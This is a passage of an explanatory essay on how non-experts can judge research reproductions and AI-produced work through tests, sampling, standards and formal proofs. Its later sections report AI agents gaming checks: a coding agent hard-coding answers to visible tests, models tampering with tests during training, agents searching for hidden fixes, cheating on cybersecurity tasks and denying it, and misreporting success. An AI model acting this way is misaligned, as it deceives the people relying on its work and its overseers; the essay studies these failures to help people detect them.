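Rerunning shared code takes little knowledge of the subject, though it may take patience with missing software and file paths that exist only on the author's computer. Collecting new data takes much more judgement. Suppose a 2009 study measured how Americans reacted to President Obama. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president or, if they run it in another country, that country's leader. Tyner and colleagues, who give this example, say the choice depends on which features of Obama matter to the claim.

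The team also has to recruit more people than the original effect size suggests, or it may miss a real but smaller effect. It should choose its criterion before seeing any results, because with 13 available it could probably find one that gives the answer it prefers.

A non-expert can help with some of these choices. A shopkeeper could point out that a furniture shop is a poor place to repeat the bakery study, since hardly anyone buys furniture four times a month. She would be less likely to know how many customers to include.

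Defenders of a finding that failed to replicate sometimes reply that the second team lacked the skill to produce the effect, which is a reasonable worry when the experiment is delicate. The Open Science Collaboration looked for signs of this and found that the strength of the original evidence predicted whether a replication would succeed better than the characteristics of either team did. This is only a correlation, and a team's general experience may be a poor guide to its skill at one particular experiment.

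Charles Ebersole and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2020, in the Many Labs 5 project. They took ten of the 2015 replications whose designs had worried the original authors beforehand, improved the designs with the help of expert reviewers, and ran the old and new versions in several laboratories. The median correlation was 0.04 with the old designs and 0.05 with the improved ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. Poor designs therefore explain little of the failure in these ten cases, where the objection had looked strongest.

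Aczel and colleagues also found no sign that analysts who rated their own expertise higher came closer to the original results, although most rated it highly. These projects are evidence against the idea that incompetence generally explains failed replications, but because they all relied on trained researchers, they don't show that an amateur would do as well.

### Handing the work to AI

At seven events in 2024, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues randomly divided 288 researchers into 103 teams to test how well people could check research with AI (*Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, 2025). Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published study and look for errors. Some teams worked without AI, and some could use ChatGPT as they liked. The "AI-led" teams had to do everything through ChatGPT, without reading the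 article, data or code themselves, which put them in roughly the position of a layperson with a chatbot.

| Team | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 94% | 1.36 | 1.42 |
| AI-assisted | 91% | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| AI-led | 37% | 0.23 | 0.51 |

The AI-assisted teams reproduced the numbers about as often as the human teams but found fewer than half as many major errors, meaning errors that could in theory affect the claims. Among the AI-assisted teams, those that used ChatGPT more reproduced the results more often and found fewer errors. Some may have relied on it too much, but the researchers did not assign how much each team used it, so this pattern is only weak evidence of overreliance.

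The models in that experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are long out of date. The journal version, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), calls the AI-led result probably a lower bound on what AI can do. Results from newer coding agents support this, at least for rerunning code. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave agents the data and code from 54 papers. Claude Code got 93.4 percent of the individual results right, and every tested result right for 78 percent of the papers. The corresponding figures for OpenAI's Codex were 62.1 and 35.8 percent. The team had selected papers whose code it could run, so these figures measure the agents' performance, not how reproducible social science is.

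Ten of the 221 tasks were impossible because data or code was missing. Claude Code recognised this every time when it had only the research files. When it also had the published paper, it recognised only 63 percent of the impossible cases and tended to take the expected number from the paper. Asking for results that matched the paper as closely as possible had a similar effect on both agents. A non-expert who has an agent check a finding should therefore withhold the published results and ask what the code produces. Otherwise the agent may copy the published answer and wrongly confirm the finding.

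Agents can also write the analysis from scratch. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, gave agents the data from 48 papers, a description of the methods and blank versions of the tables, but no original code or results. For the three best agents, 85 to 91 percent of the estimated effects had the same direction as the published ones, compared with about half expected from guessing. Most failures came from papers that described their methods incompletely or differently from their code. A rewritten program could expose an error like the 99, but somebody would still have to decide which of the two programs was right.

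Agents do less well at running machine learning experiments. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, chose one result from each of 100 recent papers, set a margin for success and gave four agents one attempt each. The best agent reproduced 41 percent of the results when the paper's code, data and trained model were available. The best rate was 27 percent when the agent had to train the model itself and 15 percent when it had to write the code. The four models were not among the strongest available, so the leading ones might do considerably better. Failed attempts used on average only 29 percent of their computing budget. The most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

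### What a reader may infer from "reproduced"

A lay reader can't tell from the word "reproducibility" alone which check a finding has passed. The 2015 project had the word in its title, but it collected new data, which SCORE calls replication. A reader can first ask whether the second team used the same data, and then whether it used the same code.

If a reproduction used the study's own data and code, the reader may infer that the published numbers come from them, but not that the code is right. Brodeur and colleagues chose studies they knew had coding errors, yet the organisers had reproduced all the selected results before the events began.

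A non-expert should ask how many other analysts reanalyzed the data from scratch. About a quarter of the analyses in SCORE did not support the original conclusion, so agreement from one analyst is modest evidence and agreement from five is considerably stronger. Reanalyzing the same data cannot show whether the result came from a lucky sample.

A successful replication with new data is the best of the three signs that an effect is real, but a single success or failure can be luck. A non-expert should ask which criterion the replication met and expect the effect to be smaller than first reported. She also can't assume that a finding that passes one kind of check would pass the others, because the Center for Open Science reports that results on the three checks were only modestly correlated.

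A baker who has read the loyalty card study can also run her own test. She can toss a coin for each of her regular customers, give cards to those who get heads, and count everyone's visits in the same way. If she includes enough customers, she will learn whether cards work in her own shop, even if researchers never agree on whether the original study replicated.

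## What happens when the producer works to pass the check

When somebody keeps trying until something passes, a check can accept a lot of bad work, even if nobody intends to cheat.

Suppose the shop owner wants a stock-ordering program so hard to write that only 1 percent of an AI system's attempts are correct. Her tests pass every correct program and 5 percent of the wrong ones, so each attempt has about a 6 percent chance of passing. If she asks for a fresh attempt after each failure, she has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.9405⁵⁰) of getting a pass within 50 attempts. But only about 17 percent of the passing programs are correct, the same as on the hard task with 1,000 freelancers.

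| Attempts she allows | Nothing passes | She gets a correct program | She gets a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 54% | 8% | 38% |
| 50 | 5% | 16% | 79% |

With one attempt, she would probably end up with no program and know it, but with 50 she would probably end up with a wrong program that had passed all her tests.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this problem on two collections of short programming tasks. They used each collection's original tests as the check and a much larger set of hidden tests to decide which programs were correct. Of the programs that passed the original tests, a larger share were wrong when a weaker model had written them. For some weaker models, the share was so large that even unlimited attempts could not match the reliability of a single attempt by GPT-4o, then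 a leading model.

Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a value to each correct program and a penalty to each wrong one that was accepted. Even if attempts were free, the best number of attempts to allow was often below ten, because the tasks that need many attempts tend to be the hard ones. When the penalty was larger than the value, the best number for a weak model could be zero. The models are old now, but the same reasoning applies to any check that sometimes accepts wrong work. Apart from kernel bugs, this is largely not a problem for proof checkers, so a producer can send Lean thousands of failed proofs without making the one it accepts less trustworthy.

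### When the producer practises on the check

In the table, 5 percent of wrong programs pass the tests, however many attempts the owner allows. That share rises if the producer learns from each attempt. For example, a freelancer who can see the owner's list of twenty orders can correct only those twenty prices and leave other mistakes alone. If a fifth of all programs are correct, and learning raises the share of wrong programs that pass from 5 to 50 percent, the chance that a passing program is correct falls from 83 to 33 percent.

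In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart noticed in British monetary policy that seemingly reliable statistical patterns tended to break down once the authorities used them for control. Goodhart's law is better known in a later wording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four variants of the law in 2018:

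- **Regressional:** anyone who picks the highest score partly picks luck, as the owner does when she accepts the first of 50 attempts that passes.
- **Extremal:** a pattern that holds in the normal range fails at the extremes. More visits to the shop usually mean more profit, but the discount that attracts the most visits would sell everything at a loss.
- **Causal:** changing the measure does not change the result that matters. The heart drugs in the CAST trial suppressed irregular heartbeats but did not prevent deaths.
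- **Adversarial:** somebody with a different goal exploits the measure. A freelancer who only wants his fee could store the right prices for the twenty listed orders and never write the discount rules.

Only the adversarial variant requires anyone to cheat.

### Surgeons and teachers

Around 1990, New York began publishing death rates for heart bypass operations, first by hospital and then by surgeon. According to the state's figures, the death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell from 4.17 percent in 1989 to 2.45 percent in 1992. Surgeons can lower their death rate by operating better or by turning away patients who are likely to die. In a survey in Pennsylvania, which published similar reports, 63 percent of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients.

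David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues (2003) compared elderly heart patients in these two states with patients elsewhere between 1987 and 1994. They included heart attack patients who never had a bypass as well as those who did, because surgeons can't improve the whole group's results by choosing whom to operate on. After the reports came out, surgeons in the two states did bypasses on healthier patients than before, relative to surgeons in other states. Very ill patients were more likely to reach suitable hospitals, but their health still turned out worse overall. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the reports did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

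Other researchers judged the reports more favourably. Eric Peterson and colleagues found in 1998 that elderly New Yorkers were no more likely than before to go to other states for bypass surgery. Deaths within 30 days of a bypass had fallen by 33 percent in New York, compared with 19 percent nationally. But the New York figure covers only patients who had the operation, so it would also have improved if surgeons had turned the sickest away.

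Teachers can influence a measure more directly, by changing their pupils' answers. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt (2003) searched test results from Chicago's elementary schools for classes whose scores jumped one year and dropped back the next, and for long runs of identical answers from many pupils in a class. They estimated that teachers or school administrators seriously cheated in at least 4 to 5 percent of classes each year. Cheating became more common when more depended on the scores.

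In 2002 the city retested more than 100 classes under closer supervision. Scores in the classes suspected of cheating fell by more than a full grade level on average, while classes that had made large gains without suspicious answers kept their gains. High scores on the original test could therefore reflect good teaching, but only a second test could distinguish them from scores raised by cheating.

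### Agents that can see the tests

AI coding agents usually run tests while they work and revise the program until it passes. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such programs did on held-out tests, which the agents had not seen. Its 30 tasks ranged from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000 lines). Each visible test covered one feature, while the held-out tests combined these features without adding any requirements. For the discount program, the visible tests might try a large order, a loyalty card and a gift voucher separately, and a held-out test would put all three in one sale.

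All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely. The gap between the two scores was larger for weaker models and tended to grow with the size of the task. The worst gap was 21 percentage points on tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks of over 25,000 lines. In the fitted trend, the gap exceeded by only a tenth of runs grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

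In the most blatant case, an agent that was supposed to write a compiler delivered a program that recognised the visible tests and printed stored answers. This program passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. The software that chose between the versions used only the visible test score, so it kept the program that printed stored answers.

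Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces did not work together. For this reason, one database program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between the two pass rates as reward hacking, meaning behaviour that satisfies a check without doing the intended task. That is a broad use of the term, because combining features may simply be difficult. When they added combined tests to the visible ones, the gap shrank from 35 to 9 points on one database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. A program that fails every test also has no gap, so a small gap doesn't prove that a program is good.

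More rounds of revision can widen the gap between gains on the visible measure and gains in realistic use. In an earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues include in an appendix, agents tried to speed up small pieces of code for graphics processors. After 10 rounds, 26.4 percent of the tasks showed a gain on the visible measure but none in realistic use. After 100 rounds, the figure was 57.8 percent.

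### Training on a check that can be fooled

Training changes the model itself, whereas an agent that only revises one program starts afresh on the next task. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. The models could earn a reward by solving the puzzle or tampering with the puzzle or its test. The researchers used a second check, which the models could not alter, to see which models had really solved it.

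Of eight models, only two learned to cheat on their own. The other six got better at the puzzle, though cheating would have earned the same reward. Khalifa and colleagues then gave those six preliminary training on about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model. They had kept every solution that passed the check the models could fool, and about 1.2 percent of these were cheats. Several of the six then learned to cheat during the main training, and one ended up cheating more than 96 percent of the time. The models' test scores rose while the share of puzzles they really solved fell. One of the larger models still hardly ever cheated.

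The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, found the same split between passing and solving in a model for repairing software. The team, which builds AI models at the Chinese company Alibaba, trained the model once on tests alone and once with a monitor. The monitor looked through the record of each attempt for shortcuts, such as searching for the project's finished fix, and reduced the reward if it found any. The results are averages over three collections of real software problems:

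| Training | Passed the tests | Passed without a detected shortcut | Passed with a detected shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 68.8% | 40.2% | 28.6% |
| Tests and monitor | 61.1% | 60.5% | 0.6% |

Someone who saw only the test scores would have chosen the worse model. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the same monitor helped train the model and then measured the result. If the model had learned a shortcut the monitor did not detect, passes that used it would count as honest. The team tried to limit this by regularly reviewing new attempts and adding any tricks they found to the monitor's list.

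*The Verification Horizon* also reports an encouraging result for outcome checks on web pages. When AI judges scored screenshots of a page, sometimes along with the code, the model learned to raise its scores by writing more and more code. A judge that clicked through the page in a browser did not reward extra length, and the model's output stayed about the same size.

### Thin tests or deliberate gaming

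A client ends up with the same faulty program whether her tests missed a case or the producer gamed them, but the cause affects what she does next. If the tests simply missed a case, adding it will catch the fault, but a producer who is gaming them may just look for another gap.

A C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision passed an established collection of more than 900 test programs. Zhao and colleagues ran it on their own tests, and it passed 97.8 percent of the visible ones and 83.3 percent of the held-out ones. Nearly all the failures were of one type: the compiler accepted faulty programs that it should have rejected. The established collection missed this fault, without any cheating, because it checked only whether valid programs ran correctly.

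Held-out tests can reveal such a gap, but they can't show whether the producer was gaming the visible tests. Researchers therefore examine how the agent got its result. NIST, the US standards institute, used software to search records of agents' actions for cheating, and people then confirmed each case of successful cheating it reported. This method can still miss some cheating.

Asking the agent whether it cheated is less reliable. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five leading models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. The institute could not find every case by reading the models' written reasoning either, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026).

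Researchers can also remove the answer and see whether an agent looks for it. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models three attempts at each of 20 difficult repairs. Gui had deleted every trace of the finished fixes and cut off the network, so no search could succeed. Nearly every model still searched for the fixes, whether in the project's later history, elsewhere on the computer or online. The models usually made an honest attempt first and searched when they got stuck. Claude Opus 4.8, the model Gui used for comparison, took one action on the list of suspicious actions, but it was a normal part of that repair.

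Gui selected tasks hard enough to provoke cheating, so the results don't show how common it is in everyday work. The study also left out OpenAI's GPT models for technical reasons. Gui had to decide what counted as cheating, and did not include cases where a model remembered the published fix from its training.

### How often models cheat

Estimates of how often models cheat vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. The UK institute counted all attempts to cheat, including failed ones. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit of 1,518 runs on cybersecurity tasks by the security company Dreadnode. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security startup Gray Swan, covers more ordinary jobs. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for real work.

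| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Runs with an attempt to cheat | 7.8% to 14.1%, depending on the model (five models) |
| Kouremetis | Passes that involved cheating | 37.1% (22 models together) |
| Gray Swan | Runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios | 0.8% to 62.8%, depending on the model (20 models) |
| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | Sessions in which the agent seriously misrepresented its success | About 2% |

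The first two studies used tasks in which agents had to break into systems or find hidden text, which may encourage them to look for loopholes. In Kouremetis's study, the models passed 41.5 percent of the time, but honestly only 26.1 percent of the time. Telling them not to cheat, with a list of forbidden behaviour and a threat of failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. But four models cheated more under some of the instructions, and some of the remaining cheating moved from web searches to other loopholes.

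Cheating rates varied most in Gray Swan's results, from 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs, and the rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from 14.1 percent in version 5 to 4.1 percent in version 5.5. Training on tests therefore doesn't have to produce a model that cheats often.

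Small differences in this ranking mean little, since the plausible range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan also defines cheating broadly, counting a case in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

A model can behave very differently depending on what it has seen other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated, but 34 percent did when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. On a new problem with no examples shown, 70 percent of the agents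 that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. A client who rejects one faked program may therefore get another from the next agent if both agents work from a shared record.

### Signs that a check is wearing out

The shop owner can't read an agent's records, but she can notice that her tests no longer tell her much. Suppose she sends each version of the discount program back with a list of the prices it got wrong. She also keeps 20 similar orders that she never shows anyone, and counts how often she has to correct a price at the till:

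| Version | Orders right on the list she shares | Orders right on the list she keeps | Corrections per 1,000 sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 11 |
| 2 | 16 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 7 |
| 3 | 19 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 7 |
| 4 | 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 8 |

Between versions 1 and 2, all three measures improve, so the program is probably getting better. After that, only the score on the shared list improves. The drop from 15 to 14 on the list she keeps could be chance, but two versions in a row without improvement on the other measures should make her doubt the rising score. She can doubt it without knowing whether the producer is cheating or only correcting the orders he can see.

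The number of later repairs is another sign. If each new version passes the tests but the owner pays for as many fixes in the following month as before, the passes have not saved her anything. She should compare months from similar times of year. If every producer she tries gets full marks, her tests can no longer help her choose between them, though they may still catch a badly broken program.

Complaints can mislead her too, because customers often complain about being overcharged but usually not about being undercharged. A program that undercharged whenever a price was in doubt could bring complaints down to zero while the shop lost money. If the freelancer's fee depended on the number of complaints, he would have a reason to write it that way. She would find the loss only by comparing some of the receipts with her own rules.

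## Keeping checks reliable and deciding where experts are still needed

The shop owner can take several precautions to keep her tests useful for longer, but each has a cost:

| Precaution | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody else writes the tests before the work starts | Tests that repeat the producer's mistakes | The owner has to settle her rules early |
| Held-out tests, replaced over time | Work that fits only the tests the producer has seen | New cases and right answers for every round |
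| Several checks of different kinds | A gap in any one check | More good work fails |
| A limit on attempts | Bad work that passes by luck | Sometimes she ends up with nothing |
| An expert inspects a random sample | Faults that all the other checks miss | The expert's fee |

A separate tester can help even when the program is correct. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) planted 46 faults in three small online services to see whose tests would catch them. An AI tester that had not seen the builder's conversation caught more than the AI builder's own tests did, though its tests occasionally expected a wrong answer. Using a tester from a different AI company did not increase the number caught. Three services are too few to rule out a benefit, however, and mixing models did help when programs voted on answers.

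To keep tests held out, Sion and April would show the producer one failing example for each fault but never the tests themselves. For example, the owner could report that an order of exactly €100 should cost €90. Because the freelancer then knows that order, the owner has to move it to the list she shares and write a new one for her private list. This is extra work, but SpecBench's results suggest that a score on visible tests alone can be badly misleading.

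A second check helps most if it misses different faults from the first. Suppose the owner's tests pass 5 percent of wrong programs and a comparison with a second program passes 10 percent. If the checks err independently, 0.5 percent of wrong programs pass both. If every wrong program that passes the tests also passes the comparison, 5 percent pass both. Requiring programs to pass both checks also means rejecting more correct ones. If each check independently rejects 10 percent of correct programs, 19 percent fail at least one.

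A limit on attempts also reduces her chance of getting a correct program. For the difficult stock-ordering program, allowing 10 attempts instead of 50 roughly halved both that chance and the chance of accepting a wrong program. A strict limit makes sense if a wrong program would be much worse for her than having none.

### Inspecting 60 programs out of 2,000

Suppose a shopkeepers' association orders 2,000 small programs for its members, and all of them pass their tests. Unknown to anyone, 5 percent are bad. The association picks 60 at random and pays a programmer to inspect them. Each has a 95 percent chance of being good, so the chance that all 60 are good is

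0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046.

The programmer therefore has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad program. If each inspection takes half an hour and costs €40, the sample takes 30 hours and costs €2,400. Inspecting all 2,000 programs would take 1,000 hours and cost €80,000.

Checking the sample finds only about three of the 100 bad programs on average, and the other 97 stay in use. But the association now knows that its tests let bad work through. It can write new tests for the three faults and run them on all 2,000 programs at almost no cost, which will catch other programs with the same faults.

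A sample of 60 gives only a rough idea of how many programs are bad. If three of the 60 are bad, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14 percent. If only 1 percent of all the programs were bad, the sample would probably contain none, and the association would need nearly 300 inspections for a 95 percent chance of finding one. If 5 percent were bad and the inspector overlooked three in ten of those, the chance that he would find at least one among the 60 would fall from 95 to 88 percent.

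The association should pick the sample after delivery, because a producer who knew which programs the expert would inspect could take care over only those. The baker tosses her coins after she receives the table for the same reason.

The required sample hardly grows with the number of programs, so 60 inspections would work about as well for 200,000 programs. A shop owner with only one program can sample her receipts instead. If 5 percent of the prices are wrong, 60 random receipts will very probably include a wrong price, even if no customer has complained. She knows her own prices, so she can check the receipts without paying an expert.

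### A statement written before the proof

An expert's work is most useful when many people can use the same check. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is an example. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* how they built the zeta function in Mathlib and stated the hypothesis. A journal published the paper in July 2025, 16 months before Alpöge released his proof, so he could not have chosen the wording to suit his argument.

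The statement takes one line, but it depends on the definition of the zeta function. Loeffler and Stoll tested that definition by proving known facts about it, such as Euler's result that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... = π²/6. A wrong definition would probably have failed one of these tests.

Publicity also helped. In a discussion that followed a Twitter post, Buzzard and Ellenberg noticed that the first version lacked a clause about the number 1. Loeffler and Stoll then needed a long calculation to show that the omission was harmless. They warned that an AI system might exploit such an oversight and appear to settle a famous conjecture when it had proved something much easier.

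In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (December 2025), Rute asked for ready-made statements of many open problems, partly because amateurs had begun using Lean to show that their proofs were right. In the same discussion, Elliot Glazer said he thought people had already thoroughly scrutinised the statement of the Riemann hypothesis. When Alpöge's 17 million lines arrived 11 months later, volunteers needed only software to confirm that the lines proved this statement.

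*Formal Conjectures*, a public collection started by Google DeepMind, applies the idea on a larger scale. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports 7,559 statements, 1,642 of them open problems. The collection already included the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about polynomials, so when somebody announced a counterexample, a formal proof could confirm it against the existing statement. OpenAI used the collection's Navier-Stokes statement for its proof, with only technical changes.

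People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution, but contributors have still had to fix 291 misformalizations. An audit of 100 statements found that 14 did not match their sources. Seven differed only slightly, four could not be proved as written, and three were weaker than intended. So writing a statement in advance protects against a producer choosing a convenient one, but the statement can still be wrong. The collection freezes numbered versions and puts corrections only in the next one, so everyone who cites a version is referring to the same statement.

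### Crash tests and their revision

Car buyers also rely on checks that experts designed. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) runs new cars into a barrier and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Buyers can look up these ratings without knowing how to design a crash test.

In 2012 IIHS added a crash test in which only a quarter of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits the barrier. At first about 10 percent of cars earned a good rating, and by 2023 nearly all did. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) found that drivers of cars rated good were 12 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than those in cars rated poor. The institute was judging its own test, and safer cars may attract more careful drivers, although the study adjusted for car type, car weight and driver demographics.

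Some car manufacturers had improved only the side that a crash test covered. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger's-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that all had good ratings for the driver's side. One performed at a good level on the passenger's side, three were acceptable, two were marginal and one was poor. In the worst, a Toyota RAV4, the structure pushed 13 inches further into the cabin than it had on the driver's side. The manufacturers weren't cheating, because IIHS had encouraged them to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more cars quickly. IIHS has rated the passenger's side since 2017, according to its timeline (2025).

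An older frontal test, introduced in 1995, became less useful in a different way. Almost every car had been passing it for years, but back seats had not become safer as quickly as front seats. IIHS's *Rear passenger protection falls short in most midsize SUVs* reports that in newer cars, the risk of a fatal injury was 46 percent higher in the back than in the front. In 2022 the institute added a second dummy behind the driver, and only four of 13 midsize SUVs earned a good rating in the revised test. In 2024 IIHS changed the scoring again to account for the position of the rear shoulder belt, which lowered the RAV4's rating from acceptable to marginal.

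Carmakers respond to revised crash tests. Potter reports in *Only One Of These Crossovers Passed The IIHS’s Updated Crash Test* that the Nissan Kicks' rating went from poor to good after Nissan changed its rear seat belts.

Euro NCAP, which rates cars in Europe, says it re-examines its criteria every three years (Euro NCAP, 2025). Its 2026 revision responds partly to drivers who complained about annoying warnings from driver assistance systems. These drivers could not have designed a test, but they knew what the old one had left out, and Euro NCAP now also evaluates these systems in real driving.

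### Work that has no standard yet

Somebody has to notice that a standard no longer works and then write a better one. That took five years for the passenger's side and 27 for the back seat. Mistakes in a shared standard also spread, since a wrong definition in Mathlib would affect every theorem that uses it.

New work often has no standard. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because it was famous and Mathlib had the definitions. According to Xena, Mathlib still lacks some of the definitions needed for the Hodge conjecture. In the discussion that Rute started, Timothy Chow pointed out that an ordinary result in a new paper is harder still, because an average reviewer can't easily tell whether the Lean version means the same thing.

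AI can write the missing definitions quickly, but the result may not be a standard that others can use. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) describe a team that was formalizing a sphere-packing result when a company finished the job with AI. The team found it easier to discard the company's code and write its own, still with a lot of help from AI. Avigad and colleagues support formalizing nearly all of mathematics but think a bad formalization is worse than none.

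The discount program has no standard either, because one shop sets the rules. But many of the same situations come up in different shops, so the shopkeepers' association could pay a programmer once to write a list of them to test, such as an order exactly at a threshold, two discounts on one sale, a refund and a customer's birthday. Each owner would fill in her own prices. If the list cost €3,200 and 400 shops used it, each would pay €8. The list would need revising when shops began to sell in a new way, for example by subscription.

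### Can AI write the checks as well?

AI systems that can write programs and proofs might also be able to write the checks, in which case non-experts would rarely need an expert. Some evidence supports this. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), a comparison of more than 200,000 files, found that agents' tests were about as strict as human ones and covered boundary cases such as zero far more often, but the agents' tests were also more likely to give different results from one run to the next. AI also helps to check formal statements. AlphaProof is regularly used to try to prove or disprove statements in the collection behind *Formal Conjectures*, and the results mostly expose misformalizations. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a public registry, Palomar, in which Comparator checks the proof and a language model separately helps to compare the formal statement with its description in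 words.

The results are much worse when agents check their own work. *FeatureArc* (2026) had coding agents add features to programs in stages. When an agent finished a stage with its own tests passing, the hidden tests for the new feature passed only 52.7 percent of the time. If the previous stage had failed, this fell to 24.5 percent. Some of the failures came from mismatched names or data types, so the feature itself may have worked. But agents also tend to write specifications poorly, even for repairs they make correctly.

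So AI-written checks look most promising when a separate system writes them from the client's description, though they can still miss anything she left out. Sion and April suggest that an AI could draft a list of what the work must demonstrate, including open questions, for a person to approve. In their example, users may read only their own documents, and the draft lists as an open question whether an administrator may read them all. A non-expert could answer that, and the list grows with the number of requirements, not with the length of the code. Sion and April did not test this part of their proposal.

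To justify relying on AI-written checks without experts, researchers would need to test them on real jobs that non-experts had ordered. They could have AI and experts write separate checks for the same jobs, let producers try for many rounds to pass each set, and have other experts inspect random samples of the accepted work without knowing which checks it had passed. If 300 inspections of work accepted by the AI's checks found nothing bad, the share of bad work among everything those checks accepted would very probably be below 1 percent. The researchers would also have to count how much good work each set rejected, because checks can let little bad work through simply by rejecting nearly everything. They would have to repeat the study as the producers improved, so this approach would still need experts from time to time.

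On present evidence, the work divides roughly as follows:

| Kind of check | What a non-expert can do alone | What needs an expert once | What needs an expert every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Run the cases, supply answers from her own rules and keep some cases back | Write a shared list of situations to try | Look for security holes that take skill to exploit, and judge whether the code will be easy to change |
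| Proof checkers | Run the checkers and compare a proof with a published statement | Build the checkers, and write and review statements and definitions that many people use | Write or review the formal statement of a new theorem or a one-off program |
| Measured results | Count outcomes, ask how many cases there were and look up ratings | Design a standard test or a fair method of comparison, then revise it when it wears out | Adjust for differences between groups in each new comparison |
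| Reproduction | Rerun shared code with an AI agent, or try a simple experiment in her own shop | Publish data, code and instructions that others can follow | Design a replication of each new study and decide what would count as success |
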